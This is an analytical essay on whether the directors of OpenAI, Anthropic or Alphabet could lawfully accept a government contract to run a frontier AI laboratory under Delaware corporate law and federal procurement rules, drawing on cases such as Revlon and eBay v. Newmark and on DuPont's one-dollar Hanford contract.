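# Whether AI companies' directors may lawfully take on a government operating contract, and how investors could challenge them

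## The question, the companies and the duties of directors

An operating contract is an agreement under which a company runs a laboratory that a government owns or sponsors. The United States has used such contracts since the Second World War, and universities, companies and other outside organisations run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. A government that wanted its own frontier AI laboratory, one that trains models among the most capable available, could likewise hire OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply the staff, the methods and perhaps the models.

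In return for its money, the government would expect public direction, a contractual right to set the laboratory's priorities and approve its main decisions. Suppose the government wants the laboratory's best researchers to spend two years on defences against cyberattacks, while the company could earn far more by having them work on its next commercial model. Under the contract, the government's choice prevails. Directors who sign agree in advance to put public direction above stockholders' returns, at least inside the laboratory, and it is not clear that corporate law allows this.

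Whether directors may lawfully take on a government operating contract depends heavily on its terms. In a fee-paying contract the government covers the company's costs and adds a profit, while in a no-fee contract it covers only the costs. A company-wide commitment would go much further, since the company would accept public direction over its whole business, including its commercial products.

### Calls for state control of frontier AI

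The idea of a state-led AI project already has some official support in Washington. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. But Gibbons finds one part of the comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, in this case the heads of AI companies.

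By the middle of 2026 the argument had moved on to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Press reports described early talks between senior Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or taking part of the profits. Adam Thierer recounts these developments in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and opposes them all. Thierer mainly objects that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, which he thinks competition does better, and that broad taxes or general regulation could meet the same concerns. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Republican politicians of handing the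 government stakes in private firms after calling Democrats socialists.

Some on the left want full public ownership of the AI companies rather than a stake. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He specified in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that he meant seizing the companies, not rescuing their owners.

An operating contract differs from each of these proposals. The government would own or sponsor the laboratory, but the company would keep its stockholders, its board and its freedom to refuse. The directors' duties matter because of that freedom, since a board would have little left to decide if the state seized the company. No offer of an operating contract to any of the three companies had become public by early December 2026. The reported talks concerned shares and profits, so the legal analysis has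 to work from a hypothetical deal and from cases about other kinds of business decision.

### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic PBC and Alphabet are all headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company's directors and its stockholders. Many of those disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without a jury.

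A corporation is a legal person that owns its assets and signs contracts in its own name. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with the state. The charter sets the classes of stock and the votes each class carries, and it can also limit what the company or its board may do. Stockholders normally elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and charter amendments. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute gives the job of running the business to the board of directors, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the company's largest commitments, and it could ordinarily approve an operating contract without asking the stockholders.

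Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders two duties. The first, the duty of care, requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. In the standard example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached this duty when they approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying on a short oral presentation and without having seen the sale agreement. A board considering an operating contract would need to be much better informed. It would want to know how many researchers and how much computing power the laboratory would absorb, what the company could otherwise earn from them, and how it could exit the contract.

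The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit, ahead of their own interests or anyone else's. The easy cases involve personal gain, such as a director who votes for the contract while negotiating for a senior government post, or one who owns part of a firm that would sell chips to the laboratory. A director who votes for it out of patriotism is a harder case because he or she gains nothing. But the Delaware Supreme Court, in its 2006 decision on Disney's payments to a departing president, said that bad faith includes intentionally acting for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests. A board that openly put the nation ahead of the company would have to explain why that description did not fit its conduct. Directors also breach the duty if they knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if doing so is profitable.

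Courts seldom ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A plaintiff has to plead and prove facts that overcome this presumption, for example that most of the board had a personal interest in the deal. If the plaintiff succeeds, the directors ordinarily have to show that the price and the process by which they reached the deal were entirely fair to the company.

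A plaintiff who cannot overcome the presumption is left mainly with a claim of waste, which means an exchange so one-sided that no person of sound business judgment could think the company received adequate value. Such claims rarely succeed. The no-fee contract is more open to one than the fee-paying contract, because the company would be lending scarce staff for no more than their cost.

An exculpation clause is a charter term that frees directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. Delaware's legislature authorised such clauses in 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, and they are now very common. They do not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, and they do not prevent a court from ordering a company to stop the challenged conduct.

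A stockholder brings a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Because the claim belongs to the corporation, the stockholder must first ask the board to pursue it, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the request impartially. Many derivative suits end at this stage, before a court has looked closely at the directors' decision.

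Two of the three companies are public benefit corporations, or PBCs, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. The directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, points out that the board decides how to weigh them. This gives directors more room to accept a public task, but pursuing a public benefit does not mean following a government's directions. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Neither mentions a government, and one state's priorities may serve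 humanity well or badly, so the directors would still have to judge for themselves whether a contract served the named benefit.

### The three companies

OpenAI Group PBC, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private on December 4, 2026 and planned to list in 2027, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out a listing that year, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board through special Class N shares. Ebrahim, writing in early 2026, put the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and concluded that the nonprofit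 had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That seems to confuse ownership with control, since appointing every director gives the Foundation far more say over the board's membership than a 26% stake normally would. Ebrahim's concern that the Foundation would largely be supervising itself is more persuasive, because all but one of the directors then sat on both boards.

Anthropic PBC, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. These shares give their holders little influence. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Founder LLC, which belongs to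 the seven co-founders, holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google own a different class of shares, which has no vote except where the law requires one. Through Google, Alphabet is an investor in one of its main rivals.

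Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, not a public benefit corporation. Several large companies have left Delaware for Texas or Nevada in recent years, but the cover of Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March 31, 2026 still gives Delaware as its legal home. The company is listed on Nasdaq, and its stockholders elect the entire board each year. Ten directors stood in 2026, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), including the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin own most of Class B, which in recent years has given them slightly more than half of all votes. Outside investors have repeatedly asked for one vote per share. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an appeal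 for support for that change, puts backing among outside stockholders at 98% in 2025. That figure is the proposal's own calculation and excludes the Class B votes, and the proposal failed.

### Whether the decision is lawful, and who could contest it

Whether directors may lawfully sign an operating contract depends on their duties, the charter and the terms of the deal. A contract might make business sense and still be unlawful, for instance if the board handed the government decisions that Delaware law requires the board to make itself. It is a separate question whether anyone is in a position to challenge the directors, and there may be no one who can, even if the contract is unlawful.

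The answer to the second question depends on who has the votes, the right to sue or the money the company needs. Outside investors cannot realistically vote out the directors at any of the three companies, but stockholders who cannot win a vote still have the right to sue. An Anthropic investor, for example, could bring a derivative suit, although Delaware allows suits over a PBC's balancing duty only by stockholders whose holdings are above a certain size. Public officials may also have a say. OpenAI's present structure depends partly on a memorandum it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general endorsed the arrangement.

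Investors can also put pressure on a board that has done nothing unlawful. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to press reports that Forlini cites. A company in that position needs its investors to put in more money, and a no-fee contract that tied up its best researchers would make them less willing to do so, even if the Delaware courts upheld it.

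## What a contract to run a government AI lab would ask of a company

How much an operating contract would cost investors depends on its terms, and the US government has used much the same ones for decades. Most come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for agencies buying goods and services. One set of rules covers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), laboratories that an agency sponsors for long-term needs and an outside organisation runs. Another covers management and operating contracts, under which a contractor runs a research or production site that the government owns or controls. Sixteen Energy Department laboratories come under both sets, according to the department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), a handbook for its contracting officials.

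The terms would vary with the agency. Only the Energy Department has ever used the management and operating form, and *Subpart 217.6* of the Defense Department's supplement excludes that department from the scheme. The Pentagon would more likely sponsor an FFRDC, in which case it would have to report to Congress on the new centre and wait 60 days before spending defence money on it. Any sponsor would also have to verify that existing sources could not meet its need effectively, which might be difficult if the company already sold its models to the government.

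### Two versions of the rules

The government began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025, and both the old and new wording are now in use. The codified rules are in section 35.017 for FFRDCs and subpart 17.6 for management and operating contracts. The new wording moves them to sections 35.401 to 35.409 and subpart 17.7. Agencies have adopted it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified text, and many have already issued contracts on the new terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. On September 18, 2026, the government formally proposed amending parts 17 and 35. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) says the proposals go further than the earlier rewrite, so a company would need to check which text governed its contract.

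*FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, from another law firm, Schwabe, describes the changes to Part 17 as mostly reorganisation, but at least one could matter to an AI company. The codified rules list the usual features of a management and operating contract, including that the work be "wholly or at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business". The marked-up comparison in Schwabe's *Part 17* (2025) shows that the new text omits the whole list. That may make it easier for a laboratory to share researchers or software with the company's commercial side. The definition still covers only the running of a particular facility, so the change does not let the government use these contracts to direct an entire company.

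### Direction, independence and outside work

The agency's power to direct the work would affect stockholders most. Under *Subpart 17.6* (2026), the contracting officer must make sure the government gets "broad and continuing rights to involve itself" in technical and managerial decisions about the work. The rewrite keeps this requirement. In practice the Energy Department chooses the subjects and performance goals, and relies on the contractor to choose the methods. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the system after the war, in 1951 compared the relationship to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The Supreme Court put more weight on the contractors' "substantial autonomy" in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982). The two descriptions are compatible. A company running a cyberdefence laboratory could decide how to train a model for the task, but could not move the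 laboratory to more profitable work.

The department is also involved in ordinary management. It reviews executive pay, takes part in the contractor's purchasing and labour relations, sets requirements for the contractor's accounting system and has its inspector general audit the accounts. AI companies would especially dislike the pay review, because they are used to setting pay quickly and privately to keep researchers from leaving.

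*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* also requires an FFRDC to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence. The sponsor chooses the work, so independence must mainly mean that commercial interests do not influence the results. If the laboratory tested AI models for the government, its staff would have to report any finding that a rival's model was safer than their employer's. An FFRDC must also be free of organisational conflicts of interest, which would be difficult for a company that sold AI to the same agencies its laboratory advised.

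These duties fall on the laboratory, not on the whole company. An industrial firm may run an FFRDC as an autonomous organisation or as a separate operating unit. The Department of Energy generally goes further and requires a subsidiary that does nothing but run the laboratory, with a guarantee from the parent that the subsidiary will perform. Using a subsidiary keeps the government from directing the commercial business, but the guarantee would require the parent to pay for the subsidiary's failures.

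In return for its duties, the laboratory gets unusual access to government facilities and staff, and to sensitive data belonging to the government and its suppliers. It must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. The parent company does not have to disclose all of its own affairs, but if the laboratory used the company's unreleased models or training methods, the sponsor would probably see those too.

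The codified rules state the government's intent that an FFRDC not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. The new wording flatly forbids it, according to the comparison in Schwabe's *Part 35* (2025). The laboratory also may not compete for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. Both versions exempt the parent and its other subsidiaries from this second restriction, so Anthropic could keep selling Claude to federal agencies while a subsidiary ran the laboratory. The ban on using privileged access is a bigger problem for a company whose main asset is what its researchers know. Someone who returned to the commercial side after two years at the laboratory would still know what they had learned there, even if they left the documents behind.

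### Costs and fees

Energy Department contracts of this kind usually reimburse the operator's allowable costs. The company would need little cash of its own, because operators pay their bills from special bank accounts that the Treasury tops up overnight. That would appeal to OpenAI, which needs cash. But the reimbursement covers only what a contractor spends, not the profit that the same people and chips could have earned elsewhere.

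Any profit has to come from the fee. The Energy Department's fee rules, rewritten in November 2024, are in *Subpart 970.15* (2024) of its supplement to the FAR. The guaranteed part of the fee is usually zero, and the contractor earns the rest by meeting performance goals. If the two sides cannot agree on the coming year's goals and maximum fee, the contracting officer sets them alone. If the contractor breaches safety requirements or fails to protect classified information, the officer can also cut a fee it has already earned.

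The permitted fee percentage falls steeply as a laboratory's costs grow. For research, the table in *970.1504-106 Fee schedules* allows 8.42% on the first million dollars of eligible annual costs but only 0.5% on everything above $500 million. A laboratory with $10 billion of eligible costs would be allowed about $55 million, or 0.55%. Officials then adjust the figure for the difficulty and circumstances of the work. The research adjustments in the department's own worked example would raise it to about $70 million. The real figure could well be lower, because an AI laboratory would spend heavily on data centres, and eligible costs exclude land, buildings and at least a fifth of the value of subcontracts.

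A larger fee needs approval from a senior procurement official. The rules allow one where success would be extraordinarily valuable, or where the contractor has to use its own facilities and equipment. An AI company that supplied its own computing could argue for a larger fee on both grounds.

A contract with no fee is also a realistic possibility. The Department of Energy's guide tells officials to ask first whether a laboratory operator should receive any fee, although that chapter dates from 2017 and the department has since replaced the rule behind it. The Defense Department's *215.404-75 Fee requirements for FFRDCs* tells officials to ask the same about nonprofit operators. DuPont, a for-profit company, built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar.

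### Inventions, liability and the way out

Since 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act has let small businesses, universities and other nonprofits keep the rights to inventions they make under federal contracts. OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic and Alphabet do not qualify because they are large for-profit companies. When a large company invents something under an Energy Department contract, the government normally takes title to the invention unless it grants a waiver.

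The department's laboratory contracts have likewise given the government ownership of data and software first produced in the work, while protecting what the contractor developed at its own expense. The government would probably own a model that the laboratory trained from scratch, but not one that the company brought with it. Ownership is less clear for a version of the company's model that the laboratory trained further on classified data. The company would be unwise to leave that to the standard clauses, because it could lose any commercial use of five years' research.

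The standard protection against liability would be of little help to an AI company because it covers only nuclear incidents. Congress created this indemnity in the 1950s for the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors, and it still applies to the Energy Department's operators. Public Law 85-804 lets some agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in national defence work, but an AI company would have to negotiate for that protection. Without it, a serious accident or the theft of a dangerous model could expose the parent to claims far larger than the fee.

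An FFRDC agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. It must set out who owns the equipment and how the parties will settle debts if the relationship ends. The Energy Department can reward an excellent laboratory operator with extra years, up to twenty in all, usually in exchange for a lower fee. The government can cancel those extra years without compensation if it no longer needs the work or lacks the money, and it can still end the contract for its own convenience.

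The operator has less freedom to leave. Under the department's standard terms for these extensions, once two years or fewer remain, the government may require the company to continue for up to two years from its latest evaluation. Losing staff is a bigger worry. The workforce at the department's sites normally stays when the contractor changes, which makes sense for people who maintain a reactor or a particle accelerator. But an AI company that moved its best researchers into the laboratory's subsidiary could find them working for a competitor after the next award. Lending the researchers to the laboratory, with a right to recall them, would reduce this risk if the government agreed.

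### A hypothetical contract in three versions

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a laboratory costs $10 billion a year to run, and the government reimburses all of it and adds a 2% fee, or $200 million. The staff and computing that the company assigns to the laboratory would otherwise earn $3 billion a year in profit.

| Version | Where public direction applies | Annual fee | Annual cost to stockholders | Cost over five years |
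|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-paying contract | The laboratory | $200 million | $2.8 billion | $14 billion |
| No-fee contract | The laboratory | None | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Company-wide commitment | All the company's work | Open to negotiation | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The five-year totals are undiscounted, so a dollar lost in the fifth year counts the same as a dollar lost today. Discounting at 10% a year would reduce the totals to about $10.6 billion and $11.4 billion.

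The 2% fee reduces the five-year loss by only $1 billion, and it is already generous by the Energy Department's standards. At a fee of $70 million, the loss would be $14.65 billion. To make up for the lost profit in full, the government would have to pay a fee of 30%, twice the 15% that federal law allows on a research contract with a fixed fee. A board could not honestly defend either version as a good deal on the fee alone.

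The result depends almost entirely on the $3 billion, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The company would lose much less if it could quickly hire replacements and rent more chips, but it could lose a good deal more if the laboratory took the few people on whom its next commercial model depended.

The company-wide commitment sets no limit on the company's potential losses, because the government could redirect any team or delay any product. If officials asked the company to hold back its next model for a year, the company might lose most of that year's growth and some customers permanently. The federal rules on laboratories contain nothing like this arrangement, so the parties would have to draft all of its terms themselves.

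### What a board could count in return

Although no court would require directors to recover the full $14 billion, they would need to be able to explain what they expected the company to gain besides the fee. Some gains are easier to defend than others.

Security clearances are probably the easiest to value. Much government work is open only to companies with cleared staff and secure premises, and running the laboratory would help a company acquire both. Because the parent remains free to bid for other federal contracts, its finance staff could estimate how many more it would win and at what margin. Their value seems unlikely to reach $14 billion unless classified work became a large part of the business.

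The company's staff would also see problems and data that no commercial customer could show them, and would learn to protect models against foreign intelligence services. The general skills they gained could improve the company's own products. Government ownership of the results, secrecy rules and the ban on exploiting privileged access would limit what else the company could use. A licence to use unclassified results commercially might be worth more to stockholders than the whole fee.

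The contract could strengthen or weaken the company's research staff, because some researchers would join for public work on a scale they could not find elsewhere and others would leave rather than work on defence projects. The laboratory could not use government-funded computing to compete with private firms. Even when chips are scarce, the board should therefore count that computing as worth little unless the contract gave the company a right to use spare capacity or to buy the equipment later.

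The contract might earn the company goodwill among officials and the American public. It might also reduce the company's sales abroad, where customers could worry about a supplier so close to the US government.

The largest possible return is protection from heavy regulation or a state takeover, which directors might believe they could head off by cooperating. Even a small change in the odds could matter. If a takeover would cost the owners $500 billion, a contract that cut its probability by 2.8 percentage points would be worth $14 billion on average. Senator Sanders's proposal for half-public ownership shows that the idea has some political support, but a board cannot infer from it how likely a takeover is or whether the contract would prevent one. A contracting officer cannot promise that Congress will leave the company alone. A successful laboratory might even encourage politicians to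 ask for more, since it would show that the company could work under public direction.

A board would have a stronger case if officials had made a specific threat, or if a bill with a real chance of passing exempted companies that ran such a laboratory. Even then, fear of a takeover would be a poor reason to accept the company-wide commitment, because the company would voluntarily give up much of the control it was trying to keep.

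## Whether an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet may put a public task above returns

If Alphabet's directors expected the clearances, knowledge and goodwill from an operating contract to be worth more than the lost profit, signing it would be an ordinary business decision. The legal difficulty arises if they expect stockholders to end up worse off but want to sign anyway because they believe the country needs the laboratory. Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, so its charter names no public benefit that the directors could weigh against that loss.

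### Whether directors must put stockholders first

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1919). Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the company, had stopped its special dividends although it held a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to build a new plant and keep cutting the price of his cars, and he said he hoped to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued for their dividends. The court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay about $19 million. But it let the new plant go ahead, because judges "are not business experts".

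Delaware's courts do not have to follow a Michigan case, but they have said much the same. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had favoured one bidder partly because its offer protected the company's debtholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not do this while selling the company. It added that directors may consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders".

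The Delaware Court of Chancery stated the rule most bluntly in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010). eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified advertising site. Newmark and Buckmaster owned the rest and ran it largely as a free community service. To keep eBay from gaining influence, they adopted a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive for an unwelcome investor to build up a larger stake. The court cancelled the plan and a related issue of stock but upheld a change to the board's election terms, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010) quotes the judge's ruling that directors could not use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". The judge did not order craigslist to start charging for its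 listings.

In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, argued that the law requires directors to treat stockholder welfare as their only end and lets them help other groups only as a means to it. He did not think the rule always produced good results, but believed that reformers would never change it if they kept denying that it existed.

Those who think boards have more freedom often point to *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Philip Wrigley owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs and refused to install floodlights for night games, which every other major league team played. A minority stockholder sued, alleging that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood and the traditions of the sport than about the club's losses. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark,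 and it did not require Wrigley to prove this.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that the supposed duty to maximise returns was largely a misunderstanding. Delaware's statute contains no such duty, and the business judgment rule lets directors give up profit for other goals in all but a few situations. Stout read *Revlon* as applying only to companies that are up for sale.

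Yosifon (2013), in *Corporate Aid of Governmental Authority*, rejects that reading, although he wants the law to protect workers, customers and communities as well. The sentence in *Revlon* about "rationally related benefits" concerned a company that was staying in business. Once a company is for sale, its stockholders have no later profits to wait for, so judges stop deferring to the board about when to seek profits. In Yosifon's view, directors owe their loyalty to stockholders both before and after the company is put up for sale.

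Yosifon reads the Delaware cases more accurately, but Stout better describes what happens in practice, since courts almost never punish directors for forgoing profit in the ordinary course of business. On either view, a board is safe if it honestly expects running a government laboratory to help the company over ten years. They disagree about a board that expects a lasting loss and admits it.

### Why the directors' stated reasons matter

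Ford, the Revlon board and the owners of craigslist were unusually frank about whom they were trying to help. Wrigley's case ended before trial, so the court was free to supply business reasons on his behalf. Judges often accept a plausible commercial explanation if the directors have not ruled it out themselves.

An operating contract would include a written term putting the government's priorities first inside the laboratory. Directors could agree to that term in order to make money, so it would not amount to an admission that they had put the public task above returns. A shipyard building a warship, for example, must follow the navy's specifications and cannot give the dock to a more profitable cruise ship halfway through, but its directors may still have taken the order to make money.

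Minutes recording that the board "accepts a loss to stockholders in the national interest" would be far more damaging, as would a public statement by the chief executive to the same effect. AI executives talk about their missions and the national interest more than most executives do, so a plaintiff would have many statements to quote.

Lawyers would advise the board to record a benefit to stockholders as its reason. This helps only if the directors believe it, because the business judgment rule presumes an honest belief. If the minutes described the laboratory as a way to win more cloud contracts, but the directors' emails showed that nobody expected any, the minutes would be evidence of bad faith.

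### Two neglected powers in Delaware's statute

Section 122 of Delaware's corporation statute lists the powers of every Delaware corporation. Alphabet's lawyers would surely cite two that seem to cover running a government laboratory. Section 122(9) lets a corporation "make donations for the public welfare" and give "in time of war or other national emergency in aid thereof". Section 122(12) lets it conduct "any lawful business" that the board "shall find to be in aid of governmental authority".

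Such lists exist because early corporations could do only what their charters specified. Open Casebook notes that courts treated even charitable gifts as beyond a board's powers. Delaware relaxed this rule in an amendment to its 1935 code, the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 132*, which let companies give charitable or "patriotic" bodies whatever sums the directors thought would benefit or protect "the corporate interests". The current section 122(9) no longer mentions corporate interests, but courts have since imposed a similar limit.

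Yosifon traced the history of section 122(12) through drafts and committee minutes. In 1950 a group of American Bar Association lawyers published a model statute that let corporations do business in aid of the United States in wartime. Ernest Folk, the professor who advised Delaware on its 1967 revision, recommended a version that also covered other national emergencies. Without such a provision, a company with a narrow charter would need a stockholder vote before taking on war work, and Folk thought there might be no time for one in a nuclear age. The 1967 text applied only when the government asked for help. In 1969 the legislature removed both the emergency requirement and the request requirement, and left no record of its reasons. It was probably following a change to the model statute, whose drafters had mentioned undeclared wars, poverty, disease and civil strife.

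Folk understood the power as a way around narrow charters. If that is all it does, it adds nothing for Alphabet, whose charter already covers "any lawful act or activity", as section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code permits. On a broader interpretation, the legislature also meant to loosen directors' duty to stockholders when they help the government. Yosifon finds some support for this in a 1960 note to the model statute, which refers to wartime "responsibilities" that a corporation would not normally take on. It is also odd that the drafters singled out government work if they wanted only to widen the range of permitted businesses.

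Robert Rhee, another law professor, has proposed a version of the broader interpretation limited to emergencies. His example was Bank of America's purchase of the failing investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2008, which federal officials pressed the directors to complete. Rhee argued that section 122(12) should have allowed the directors to go ahead even if they thought the deal bad for stockholders, so long as they thought it necessary to prevent a financial collapse and Bank of America would survive. An AI company could make a similar argument after a devastating cyberattack. But the legislature deleted the emergency condition in 1969, so one is hard to find in the present text.

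Yosifon thinks Delaware's courts would probably reject any exception to the directors' duties, and this seems right. A corporate power lets the company do something, but the directors' duties still determine whose interests they must serve when they use it. Section 122 also gives every corporation the power to make contracts, and nobody thinks this allows a director to award a relative an overpriced contract. Under section 121, in Justia's *2012 Delaware Code* (2012), corporations remain subject to the statute's "restrictions and liabilities". The Delaware Supreme Court said more generally in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971) that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

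No court had interpreted section 122(12) when Yosifon wrote, so the broader view remains arguable. The section would at least defeat any claim that running a government laboratory is outside a company's purposes. A sympathetic judge might also take it as a sign that the legislature considers such work respectable. But the section would be a weak defence for directors who had admitted that the contract was bad for stockholders.

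### How much a company may give away

The two leading Delaware cases on corporate generosity concern charitable gifts. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), Girard Henderson controlled a family investment company and had it give $528,000 to a foundation that was planning a camp for underprivileged boys. His former wife's company, a stockholder, objected. The Court of Chancery asked whether the gift was reasonable and decided that it was. The investment company's income was about $19 million that year, and the gift cost its stockholders less than $80,000 after tax. The court also thought that such gifts helped to justify large private fortunes to the public, which benefited stockholders in the long run. A board that hoped running a government laboratory would prevent a state takeover would be making much the same argument, although far more would be at stake.

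The sums in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991) were much larger. Occidental Petroleum planned to spend about $50 million on a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and about $36 million more to help run it. Stockholders sued and reached a settlement that limited the building costs. The trial judge plainly disliked the settlement but approved it because the stockholders' claims looked weak, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision. Neither court held a trial on the gift itself, so *Kahn* is weaker support for such gifts than it first appears.

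Yosifon reads these cases as requiring that a gift be modest compared with the company's wealth and plausibly connected to stockholders' interests. This test is stricter than the waste standard, and after *Kahn* the directors may have to show that the gift was reasonable before the business judgment rule protects them. Yosifon suggests that a court might apply the same test to business done under section 122(12). Folk had assumed that the business judgment rule would protect such decisions from the start.

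The no-fee contract would do surprisingly well on the first condition. Alphabet's net income in 2025 was $132.2 billion, according to an analysis of its latest stockholder votes, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Under the hypothetical contract, the company would give up $3 billion a year, about 2.3% of that income. Henderson's gift was about 2.8% of his company's income. But a judge might well hesitate over the five-year total of $15 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of Hammer's museum.

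A court would more likely treat the deal as a contract than as a gift, since the government would repay Alphabet's costs and give it access to data, facilities and problems it could not get elsewhere. The stockholders would then have to prove waste. In *Lewis v. Vogelstein* (1997), the Court of Chancery said there is no waste if the company receives "any substantial consideration" and the board judges in good faith that the deal is worthwhile. The no-fee contract should meet that test, but a version in which Alphabet also paid for the data centres, or handed over an existing model and kept no right to use the improvements, might not.

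### DuPont's one-dollar contract

DuPont, an ordinary Delaware corporation, once accepted a task of this kind. In November 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the company to design, build and operate the plant that would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Its executives were reluctant because they knew chemistry and explosives but not nuclear physics, the dangers were hard to estimate, and other war work was already stretching their engineers. Groves told DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, that President Roosevelt and his senior military advisers considered the project vital and that Germany might be ahead.

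In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves described the board meeting that followed. Each director found a paper lying face down on the table. Carpenter said that the executive committee recommended accepting the job, and that the directors could read the secret details before voting. None of them turned the paper over, and they approved the contract.

DuPont asked for its costs and a fee of one dollar. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had examined arms makers' profits, and the press had called DuPont and its competitors "merchants of death". The company wanted to avoid that accusation after another war. It also gave the government the patents and said it wanted to leave the atomic business after the war. In return, the government agreed to cover DuPont's losses and any claims against the company.

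The terms of DuPont's contract also protected its stockholders, although people remember the patriotic reasons. The indemnity removed the risk that an accident would ruin the company, and refusing a profit protected a reputation that mattered to its ordinary chemical business. A modern board could defend a no-fee contract on similar grounds if it obtained a similar indemnity. AT&T managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, without a fee from 1949 to 1993.

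No stockholder is known to have sued over DuPont's contract. The project was secret until August 1945, so stockholders could not have objected before then, and few would have wanted to sue just after the war. DuPont's example therefore shows that a respectable board thought such a contract proper, but not that a court would have agreed.

Copying the vote itself would be dangerous, because after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, directors who declined to read about the largest risk in the company's history would risk a claim that they had breached their duty of care. Secrecy would be a problem for an AI laboratory too, since some directors might not hold security clearances. The board could form a committee of cleared directors to study the classified parts and explain the cost and risks to the others as fully as the law allowed.

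### Who would decide at Alphabet

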